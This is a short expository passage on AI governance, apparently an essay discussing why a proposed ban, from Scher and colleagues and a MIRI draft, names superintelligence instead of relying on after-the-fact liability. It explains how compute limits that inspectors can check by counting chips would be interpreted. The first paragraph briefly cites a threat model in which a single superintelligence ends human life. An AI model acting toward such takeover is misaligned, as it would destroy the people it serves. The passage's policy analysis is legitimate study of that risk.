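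Scher and colleagues have a more basic reason for rejecting a law that applies only after harm occurs. They think that a single superintelligence built anywhere could end human life, leaving nobody to enforce the law. Readers who consider that outcome very unlikely will see less reason to accept a ban. But the argument does explain why a safety law might need to name what it is trying to prevent, while a commercial contract usually doesn't need to.

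Naming superintelligence also helps officials apply the rest of a law. They need to know the purpose of a compute limit to judge whether a redesign defeats that purpose, or whether the limit should rise or fall. MIRI's draft gives superintelligence as the reason for limits that inspectors can check by counting chips and operations.
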